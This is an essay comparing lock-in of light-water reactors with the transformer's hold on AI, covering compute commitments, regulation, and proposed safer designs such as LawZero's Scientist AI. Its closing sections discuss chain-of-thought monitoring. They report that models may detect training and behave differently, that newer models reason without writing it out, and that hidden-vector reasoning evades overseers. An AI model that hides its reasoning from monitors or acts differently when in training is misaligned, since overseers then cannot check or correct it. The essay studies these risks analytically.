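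A further amendment on 10 November raised the total slightly, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of it, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due within a year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the earlier figure, depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

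These contracts commit Anthropic to computing on a huge scale, but not to transformers. If its researchers found a better architecture that ran on the same chips, the company could use the capacity for that. An architecture that needed different chips would be at a disadvantage, because Anthropic would have to pay for them on top of the capacity it had already reserved. This disadvantage should shrink over time, since much of the capacity due after 2030 will probably come from chips that nobody has designed yet.

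### Building beyond the tested sizes

In 1968 the average reactor that American utilities ordered was more than four times as powerful as the largest one that had run for a full year. AI developers have scaled up in bigger steps. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before. Patel and Singh estimate that Meta used about 20 times as much training compute for the largest of its first Llama 3 models as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Britain also tried to enlarge its advanced gas-cooled reactor by a factor of about 20, with much worse results.

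Developers have better evidence than the utilities had. They train a series of small models and plot the error in predicting text against training compute. The results usually lie close to a curve called a scaling law:

error ≈ *E* + *A* / *C*^α

Here *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and α are constants the developer estimates from the small models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the error by about 11%. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The utilities had no such curve and waited years for results from full-size plants. A training run lasts months, and a developer can stop it early if the error doesn't fall as expected.

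A scaling law predicts a model's error, but not how useful the model will be or what customers will pay for it. In 2020 Hooker doubted that ever larger networks were sustainable, citing an image network that nearly doubled in size while its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models have since become far larger and far more capable, so diminishing returns on one test were a poor guide to the value of scale.

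The closest parallel with the 1960s is financial. Utilities ordered dozens of plants before they knew what the first large ones would cost, and then demand for electricity slowed. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic has likewise secured its computing capacity before demand is clear. If demand fell short, Anthropic could face painful losses, but they would show little about the merits of the transformer, just as the slump of the 1970s showed little about the merits of light-water reactors.

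### Did transformers win on merit?

The argument that today's AI architecture won on merit is strongest for neural networks as a whole. Symbolic AI had the established programming languages, the trained researchers and much of the government funding, but neural networks still overtook it. In Arthur's model, an option that far behind can win only if its advantages are large or something outside the market changes. Both were true of neural networks. GPUs provided the computing power they had lacked, and they then performed much better at recognising images and speech.

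The transformer's merit is harder to judge. In 2017 Google's researchers set a new record in translation after training one for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Such fast training was an advantage for anyone who owned GPUs, but it partly reflected how well the design suited the chip. A 2020 comparison by OpenAI researchers is more useful because it measured error instead of speed. Recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size but did worse on later ones. Faster chips wouldn't remove that difference, because a recurrent network has to compress everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access any earlier token.

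For images, some of the transformer's lead came from the engineering effort put into it. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work in which researchers gave convolutional networks many of the same engineering improvements, and the networks could then compete with transformers on large image collections. They also cite a review of metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two things are. Once the reviewers allowed for computing power, they found little progress in over a decade. Researchers often tune a new method carefully but not the old one they compare it with, so a series of published wins can make the new method look better than it is.

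In October 2025, two Chinese companies published language-model results that support different conclusions. One of them, Moonshot, trained models of 48 billion parameters with the same data and methods. One model used full attention throughout, while the other replaced it in three of every four layers with a form that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory. The mixed model did better on most tests and needed up to 75% less cache. This is good evidence that developers had been using more full attention than they needed, although the mixed model still used it in a quarter of its layers.

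MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention for its M2 model after releasing a mixed model earlier that year. Its engineers explained that mixed models had seemed just as good in small trials and on standard tests but were weaker at scale on multi-step reasoning problems. They also said that the software for kinds of attention that need less computation was much less mature. The first reason is about merit, while the second is the kind of disadvantage that lock-in creates and would shrink if more developers used the alternative.

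## How hard it is to switch: reactors and AI compared

Immature software was one of MiniMax's reasons for returning to full attention. The software would improve if more developers used alternatives to full attention, but each developer does better to wait for the others. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996), which uses the electric car as its example, lists six ways an industry might get out of such a position: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, technological breakthroughs, changes in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. The nuclear industry has experienced at least three of these (crises, new regulation and niche markets).

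### Why accidents didn't help rival reactors

A crisis helps a rival design only if people blame the dominant one. After reactor accidents, voters and governments mostly blamed nuclear power as a whole. Chernobyl's reactor had little in common with the plants in Western Europe, but Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year. Their government then closed the country's last three plants, which were a gas-graphite reactor, a pressurised-water reactor and a boiling-water reactor. After Fukushima, Germany hurried to close all its reactors and Japan kept almost all of its reactors shut for years, but neither country ordered a different type.

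An accident at a light-water plant may not help rival reactors, even if it hurts light water most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility values a light-water plant at 12, a rival reactor at 9 and a gas-fired plant at 8. The accident lowers light water's value by 5. It also lowers the rival's by 2, because regulators, lenders and neighbours become warier of every reactor. Light water has lost its lead, but both reactors are now worth 7, so the utility buys the gas plant.

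Since 1975, American law has required the owner of every large reactor to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the operator's insurance. A utility with a helium-cooled reactor would therefore help pay for an accident at another company's light-water plant.

An AI accident might have a similar effect, since few customers know or care which architecture a model uses. They would blame the company or AI in general. A cost crisis would be different, because engineers can trace it to a particular part of the design. The transformer's growing memory cache is one such problem, and developers are already responding to it.

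### Rules and fuel made for light water

American licensing rules developed around light-water reactors. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the two existing sets of rules date from 1956 and 1989 and contain many requirements specific to light water. The emergency cooling rule, for example, limits the temperature of the metal around the fuel to about 1,200°C and applies to uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes. This gives designers of light-water reactors a clear target, but the designer of a pebble-bed reactor, which has no metal tubes, has to work out an equivalent and persuade the regulator to accept it.

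The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has added an optional third set of rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. In *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC acknowledges that it developed the older requirements mainly for light-water reactors. Under Part 53, applicants show that their plant achieves certain safety outcomes and have more choice about how to achieve them. For example, a combination of barriers, including coatings on the fuel, can replace a single containment building.

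The new rules leave light water with some of its advantage. Orrick warns that they require more analysis from applicants, because the safety case depends more on estimates of how often things fail and what happens next. Light-water plants have far more operating data for such estimates than their rivals do, so a rule that treats all technologies alike can still be easier for light water to satisfy. Part 53 also allows the kind of containment that Edwin Lyman criticises, so it may make rivals easier to license without making them safer.

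Regulation did not completely block other reactor types. The three leading American projects with such reactors all applied under the older rules, and all have construction permits. One of them, TerraPower, got its permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026). The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first for a commercial power reactor of a type other than light water. It came 51 years after the commission opened in 1975, but for most of that time hardly anyone was applying.

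Fuel supply also makes switching reactors difficult. Cowan and Hulten stress that lock-in can come from neighbouring industries as well as the industry itself, and uranium enrichment is a clear case. Many new designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, but most Western plants supply light-water reactors and stop at about 5%. The extra enrichment is not very hard. If the leftover uranium contains 0.25% uranium-235, enriching to 19.75% takes only about 40% more work per gram of uranium-235 than enriching to 4%. But enrichment companies don't want to build the equipment until someone orders the reactors, which buyers don't want to do without a fuel supply. TerraPower had planned to buy its first fuel from Russia, then the only commercial source. The invasion of Ukraine ended that plan in 2022, and TerraPower delayed its 2028 opening by at least two years.

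### Buyers who want something else

In Arthur's model, a niche market consists of buyers who prefer a rival technology so strongly that they choose it despite the leader's experience. Canadian utilities were such buyers in the 1970s. Today the best candidates are chemical companies, because they need steam hotter than a light-water reactor can make.

Dow wants to replace old power and steam equipment at its chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. Light-water reactors heat steam to about 300°C, while the Xe-100, a helium-cooled pebble-bed reactor from X-energy, should reach about 565°C. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the NRC approved four Xe-100s in November 2026, after an 18-month review. Each would produce 80 megawatts of electricity. The expected emergency planning zone is 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres around a conventional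 light-water plant, which makes it easier to put a reactor beside a factory. But Dow has not decided to build, and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The reactors could start early in the 2030s.

A Chinese project has also chosen pebble-bed reactors to supply industrial steam. The plant, a larger successor to the HTR-PM, will serve a petrochemical complex at Xuwei. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* gives 6 November 2026 as the start of construction. Xuwei will also have two pressurised-water reactors, which will produce steam for the pebble-bed reactors to heat further. The pebble-bed design has thus found a market partly by working alongside light-water reactors rather than replacing them.

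Technology companies are the other new buyers. They want a lot of steady power for data centres and can afford to pay extra for it. Google has an agreement with Kairos Power, whose reactors use molten fluoride salt as a coolant but keep the fuel solid and coated. ANS's *Breaking ground on a new approach to construction* reports that Kairos started work in April 2026 on Hermes 2, a 50-megawatt plant in Oak Ridge. Kairos expects it to produce power in 2030 and plans to supply Google with 500 megawatts by 2035. Kairos also builds full-size mock-ups without nuclear fuel. It used the latest one to test precast concrete shielding and remote maintenance, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). Rickover said practical reactors get stuck on apparently trivial matters like these, and a mock-up is a fairly cheap way to find them.

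A server works equally well on power from any reactor, so data centres don't give new reactor types a niche the way chemical plants do. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years. That light-water reactor should supply about 835 megawatts, more than Kairos has promised Google by 2035. Technology companies increase demand for nuclear power generally, and rival designs get a share of it partly because few idle light-water plants are left to restart.

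The largest American project is TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) describes a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor with a store of hot molten salt that can temporarily raise the plant's output to 500 megawatts, which could suit a grid with a lot of wind power. TerraPower announced the start of construction in April 2026, but World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that the main contractor left in September, before taking on the full construction contract. TerraPower has to find a replacement but still plans to open the plant in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026). The federal government has agreed to pay up to half the cost, as much as $2 billion, under a programme that also supports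 X-energy's project. Even with private buyers, both designs still depend on government support.

### Is light water's hold weakening?

Orders for new plants are better evidence of lock-in than the reactors already running. The next table combines the IAEA's operating figures with its December 2025 figures from *Under Construction Reactors*.

| Type | Operating | Under construction |
| --- | --- | --- |
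| Pressurised water | 307 | 55 |
| Boiling water | 43 | 2 |
| Heavy water | 46 | 1 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 |
| Gas-graphite and water-graphite | 19 | 0 |
| Light water's share | 84% | 92% |

Light water is becoming more dominant, and accounts for 96% of the reactor capacity under construction. The IAEA's more recent *Under Construction* lists 77 reactors in July 2026 but doesn't divide them by type. China is building 37 of them. None are in the United States, probably because the IAEA counts construction from the first major pouring of concrete for the reactor building, which Natrium had not reached.

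The most striking case is Canada, which held out longest against light water and is now building a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor at Darlington in Ontario. The reactor will need enriched fuel, which Canada designed CANDU to avoid. Ontario's utility chose this light-water design despite the province's decades of experience with heavy water. Increasing returns can explain the choice, since other countries may order the same model and share the costs of developing it. Merit can also explain it, if a small boiling-water reactor is easier to build.

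Fast reactors are the main exception. China is building two of the four, and India and Russia one each. India's 500-megawatt reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026 (JAIF, 2026), 22 years after construction began. The country has little uranium and has long planned to breed its own fuel, so its government has persisted with a project that few private buyers would have paid for. India also continues to build heavy-water reactors. These programmes show that a state with a strong preference can stick with a design other than the dominant one, as Canada once did, but other countries have shown little sign of following India.

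It is too early to say that the lock-in of the 1960s is ending. Regulators have accommodated other designs, and several of these designs have serious customers. But the Natrium reactor and Dow's four reactors would together produce 665 megawatts, less than one large light-water plant. General Atomic had orders for far more than that in the early 1970s and lost them all. Abandoning a permit costs much less than abandoning an order. A second order for one of these designs would be stronger evidence of change if it came without federal money, from a buyer who knew what the first one cost.

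### The same measures for AI

AI developers face different conditions from reactor builders, and the difficulty of switching depends largely on whether they change only the architecture or the chips as well. The costs and times for a new chip come from Hooker. The other AI entries are approximate.

| Measure | Reactor type | AI architecture, same chips | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working life | 60 years or more | Often a year or two per model | About five or six years |
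| Cost of a trial | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars for a small model, far more at full size | $30 million to $80 million |
| Time for a trial | About a year for a tiny test reactor, often a decade or more for a power plant | Weeks to months | Two to three years |
| What a switch can reuse | Site, turbine and grid connection | Chips, data, staff and most software | Data and some software |
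| Who has to agree | Owner, lenders, regulator, fuel supplier and often a government | One developer | Developer, chip designer and chip factory |
| Rules built around today's design | Many | None that name the transformer | Some that assume digital arithmetic |

On all of these measures, changing an AI architecture is far easier than changing a reactor type. Changing the chips falls in between, and large spending commitments such as Anthropic's make it harder.

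The cost of trials matters because a single trial can mislead. In the earlier example of ten power plants, the government had a one-in-four chance of dropping a good new design after one trial. If trials were cheap enough for the government to run five and follow the majority result, that chance would fall to about 10%. With fifteen trials, it would be under 2%.

AI developers can often afford this many trials. Moonshot compared full and mixed attention in models with 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and trained each model on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training one model takes 2.5 × 10²² operations. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 17,500 hours, which costs roughly $45,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Salaries and failed attempts would add to that, but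 hundreds of organisations could afford such a trial.

Repeating small trials doesn't help, though, if they all miss the same weakness, as MiniMax's did with hard reasoning. A full-size test of a new architecture can cost as much as a small power station, and only a few companies can pay for one. They would be taking a risk like the one utilities took in the 1960s, but they would learn the result much sooner.

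Nuclear trials have also become quicker. *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) describes a small Texas reactor for making isotopes. It was the fifth to sustain a chain reaction in a Department of Energy programme that had chosen its first projects only about a year earlier. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use such government authorisations when they apply to build commercial plants. A brief chain reaction provides little evidence about a design's cost or reliability, but the programme's speed suggests that some of the slowness of reactor trials came from policy rather than physics.

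### What carries over to a rival

Of all the rows in the table, the one on reuse bears most directly on Arthur's theory. In his model, experience with technology A helps only A. Suppose instead that a share *q* of the experience gained with either technology also helps the other. An S buyer, who naturally prefers B, then switches to A only when

*m* − *n* > (*d* − *c*) / [*s*(1 − *q*)]

In the numerical example, the critical lead was 20 adoptions. It rises to 40 if half of all experience with one technology carries over to the other, and to 200 if nine-tenths does. The average time to lock-in from an even start grows with the square of the critical lead, so with a critical lead of 200, lock-in would take about 40,000 adoptions on average instead of 400.

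Nobody has measured *q* for reactors or AI, but it must be higher for a new AI architecture that uses the same chips than for a sodium-cooled reactor. The new architecture can use the same training text and data centres, and most of the same reinforcement learning methods. A sodium-cooled reactor can use a familiar turbine, but it needs different fuel, pumps and safety calculations. For a chip that works on a new principle, *q* may be closer to the reactor's.

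Carry-over matters more because AI prices are falling so fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a difficult science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

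A rival architecture might be able to do today's work for a tenth of the price but need two years of development. At Epoch's rate, the transformer would become 169 times cheaper in that time. The rival would then reach the market costing about 17 times as much as the transformer if none of those improvements helped it, or a tenth as much if all of them did. Better chips should help both designs if they do similar arithmetic, but years of work on making attention faster may help only the transformer. Epoch's estimate doesn't separate these sources of improvement, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

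Light-water reactors kept their market while becoming much more expensive, so lock-in doesn't require a falling price. The quick fall in AI costs also helps anyone who wants to switch. Last year's model soon loses most of its commercial value, so a developer has less to protect than the owner of a power station.

### Rules that count operations

AI laws are much newer than nuclear licensing rules, and the most prominent ones use thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

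Neither law mentions transformers, but both are based on the assumption that more capable models need more training compute, which developers learned largely from transformers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European threshold. A model with a new architecture that reached the same ability with a tenth of the compute would stay well below it.

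The old American reactor rules created extra work for rivals to the light-water design, whereas a compute threshold can exempt rivals to the dominant AI architecture if they use less compute. That makes lock-in less likely, but it also means that a powerful model could escape the duties because it was efficient. The European law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and change the threshold as algorithms improve.

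Unusual chips would be harder to fit into rules that count operations. An optical chip may do a calculation by letting light pass through it, so regulators would have to decide what counts as one operation. A developer could then have to negotiate with them, much like the designer of a reactor with no metal fuel tubes.

### Leaving the transformer or refining it?

The mixed model that Moonshot published in October 2025, Kimi Linear, is a good test of how a switch might happen. In a full-attention layer's cache, each earlier token has a key, which roughly records what kind of query the token should match, and a value, which is the information it supplies. Three-quarters of Kimi Linear's attention layers instead keep a single table of fixed size, and update it at each token:

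new table = faded table + β × key × (value − value the faded table gives for that key)

The layer first weakens the old entries. Then it looks up the new token's key in the table and corrects the table by a fraction β of the error. Older details fade or interfere with each other, so the remaining layers use full attention, which lets the model retrieve earlier tokens exactly.

Kimi Linear is a refinement of the transformer by most standards. Moonshot kept the repeated layers, the specialised sub-networks, training by next-token prediction and the same GPUs. But most of the model's sequence-handling layers carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, which makes them a form of recurrent network, the design that the transformer displaced.

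Developers can even convert a model after training it. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) turned trained transformers into mixed models by reusing the weights from their attention layers. The mixed models kept a quarter of the attention layers and performed about as well as the originals in chat tests, and the conversion needed only the computing power of a university laboratory. This corresponds to a very high value of *q* in the model above.

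AI developers could therefore leave the transformer gradually. If they later find a way to remove the last attention layers, they will have changed architecture without writing off their chips or rebuilding their software libraries from scratch. Reactor builders cannot switch gradually, because nobody can make a core that is three-quarters light water and one-quarter helium. Even at Xuwei, the two types are separate reactors that share a steam system. However, AI developers can switch gradually only to designs that run well on today's chips, which excludes ideas that have lost Hooker's hardware lottery.

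### A bet on the transformer

Two computer scientists, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet on how long the transformer will last. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmark tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

Manifold's traders gave Frankle a 64% chance. In October 2025, the 19 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading. With less than a month to go, the higher figure looks more reasonable, since almost all the leading models are transformers. The main doubt is about the wording, because a strict judge might say that a model with mostly recurrent layers is no longer "Transformer-like". The leading American companies also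 don't publish their designs in enough detail for an outsider to check.

One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that happens, the transformer could keep its lead for lack of challengers, much as light water did in the late 1970s. By contrast, Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that somebody will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on recurrent networks.

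If Rush wins, a new design will have overtaken one with a lead of almost ten years, which would be strong evidence against lock-in. A win for Frankle would be much weaker evidence for lock-in, since the transformer would also still be ahead if it were simply the best design anyone had found.

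## Is a safer AI architecture being passed over?

If the transformer keeps its lead for lack of competition, safety suffers only if a competing architecture would have been safer. Critics of light-water reactors could point to working alternatives, such as the sodium-cooled reactor that shut itself down in 1986 after engineers stopped its pumps. The safer AI designs that researchers recommend are mostly still proposals.

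### What "safer" could mean

An AI system might be safer because engineers can prove how it will behave, because they can understand how it works, or because it has no goals of its own. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a neural network that forecasts the weather has no goals, but its parameters are as hard to interpret as a chatbot's.

Engineers can already prove facts about very small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons, the simple units that make up a network's layers. For any input, each neuron is either on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their software therefore had to rule out most of them in bulk. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about 350,000 neurons. The aircraft networks also had exact requirements, such as how to respond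 to a distant, slower plane, while nobody has written an equally exact definition of deceiving a user.

Fishman and Hancox-Li expect general-purpose networks to be harder to interpret, at least at first. Engineers used to choose a model's inputs in forms that people understand, whereas a modern network finds its own patterns in raw data. Networks that handle both text and images also combine information in ways that nobody fully understands.

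A system can be more or less goal-directed. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. They want to limit goal-directedness and affordances while increasing intelligence as far as possible.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that AI models acquire unwanted goals from the way they are trained. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting results or pleasing the people who rate its answers. If he is right, replacing the transformer wouldn't help unless developers also changed how they train its successor.

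### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version in mathematical detail.

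Its core is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead calculates how likely a piece of text is to come next, so it can assign a high probability to a popular falsehood.

LawZero wants to relabel the data before training. It would label direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a blogger writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the recorded fact is that the blogger wrote it. Whether the vaccine is dangerous becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is. A second component, the Explainer, generates possible hidden facts that could account for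 the evidence. Bengio and colleagues expect this to stop the Predictor from copying the aims of the people whose writing it learns from.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by deliberately playing badly.

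Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that moves one step left or right at random. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the Predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every such forecast is correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without losing any accuracy. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast at position *z* minus one half, so that a positive value pushes the marker right. Consequence-invariance requires

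*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

To steer the marker to position 5 from anywhere further left, the Predictor would have to push right at both 3 and −3. It can't, because under the equation a push to the right at 3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. But the equation allows steering towards 0, which means pushing left at 3 and right at −3. The protection therefore depends on symmetries in the situation, and Bengio and colleagues haven't worked out how many real situations have them.

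A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It is ordinary code that people can inspect, and it asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out (*p*₁) and if it doesn't (*p*₀). It calculates

increase in log-odds = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. In one of LawZero's examples, a user wants to know whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. If withholding it leaves a 1% chance, the increase is about 3.7. With a limit of 0.1, the system would refuse to answer.

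The design depends heavily on this guardrail, because an honest Predictor would also answer questions about toxins truthfully. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor isn't motivated by moral principles, although it can predict whether an action would violate them. Someone who stole the Predictor and removed the guardrail could get candid, well-informed answers to dangerous questions. The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about toxins, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave something dangerous behind, much as a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

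### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the parameters are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

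The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training doesn't reward Predictors for being dangerous, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous ones. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 initially healthy users over 100 risky turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

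They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a Predictor uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose one Predictor in a million consistently underestimates how much harm flattery can do. That fault could cause all 10,000 errors, so *R* would be about one in a million, far larger than 10^−20,000. Fukushima's backup generators failed for a similar reason, since one tsunami could flood many of them at once.

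Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Networks with random parameters almost never predict as well as trained ones, so researchers can't just sample good untrained Predictors and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar error. Finding many would disprove the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

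The theorem also leaves out misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes and the safety of agents that use the Predictor. It measures harm by what a perfect reasoner would expect from the training data, so both the Predictor and the theorem could miss a hazard that is absent from the data. Small risks can also add up. With a limit of 0.1, 50 answers each just below it could together multiply the odds of harm by more than 100, so developers would have to set a limit for the whole series too.

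### A checked proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio also co-wrote, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model represents how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a guarantee or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

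For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model could be a set of equations for how insulin changes blood sugar, with a range of values to allow for differences between patients. The specification would require that blood sugar never fall dangerously low. The verifier would then check a proof that the doses the AI can choose keep every patient in the model safe. The AI could be a transformer, because the guarantee comes from the proof and the limits on the doses.

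The guarantee is only as good as the world model:

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm if the model is right)

If the proof limits the probability of harm to 0.1% a year, but the model has a 1% chance of leaving out something important, such as how an infection changes a patient's need for insulin, the total probability of harm could be as high as 1.1%. A better proof can reduce only the 0.1%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require a complete model of the world, but the model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and overestimate any it can't describe exactly. Engineers could attempt this for an insulin pump, but for an assistant that advises millions of people, they would need equations for how people respond to advice.

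Writing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle too. When Australian researchers verified the core of an operating system in 2009, about 8,700 lines of code required around 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now reports that language models are making this kind of software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This is probably the best recent news for guaranteed safe AI, and it comes from the architecture that is said to be holding it back. Easier verification doesn't help much with the world model, though, because a proof checker can't test whether the model's equations match reality.

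### No working prototype yet

Neither AI proposal has had the kind of test that rival reactors passed. Oak Ridge ran its molten-salt reactor for several years, and engineers in China cut the power to two working helium-cooled reactors. A comparable AI test would require training a Predictor good enough to be useful, then having outsiders spend months trying to make it dangerous.

LawZero had not shown a working product by November 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the procedure for relabelling the data has to achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it.

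LawZero lists one experiment on its research page, but it used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique developers sometimes use in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a useful warning about current models, but the experiment did not test whether a Scientist AI would be safer.

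The dominance of transformers does little to explain why there is still no prototype. A Predictor is a neural network that can run on ordinary accelerators, and hundreds of organisations can afford to train a small one. Molten-salt engineers needed a government to pay for a larger prototype, whereas LawZero mainly needs small-scale evidence that its method works and a way to prepare its data.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

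Some alternatives to the transformer could be less safe. Today's models usually work through a hard problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety, because a person or another AI can read the reasoning and notice a plan to cheat.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long series of reasoning steps has to continue through the text it writes, which people can read. This makes written reasoning partly an inherent safety feature, a little like boiling, which reduces the power of a light-water reactor. Written reasoning is less dependable than boiling, since a model can leave things out or include steps that didn't affect its answer.

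A model that reasons in hidden vectors feeds a list of numbers from its last layer back into its first instead of writing out its reasoning. Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to do this in 2024. The design is attractive because a vector can carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits. But nobody can read such a vector without special tools, so a company that adopted this design for its efficiency would lose the easiest way of checking what its model is doing.

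The transformer's advantage in readable reasoning is real but shrinking. Other architectures can also keep reasoning in text. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, for example, replaces most of its full attention with a form of recurrent memory but still writes one token at a time. Using a transformer also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

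A change of architecture could also waste some of what researchers have learned about transformers. Early evidence suggests the loss would be modest for designs that are still neural networks. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied several methods developed for reading and steering transformers to recurrent language models and found that most worked. Researchers might have to start again with a chip or learning method based on a different principle.

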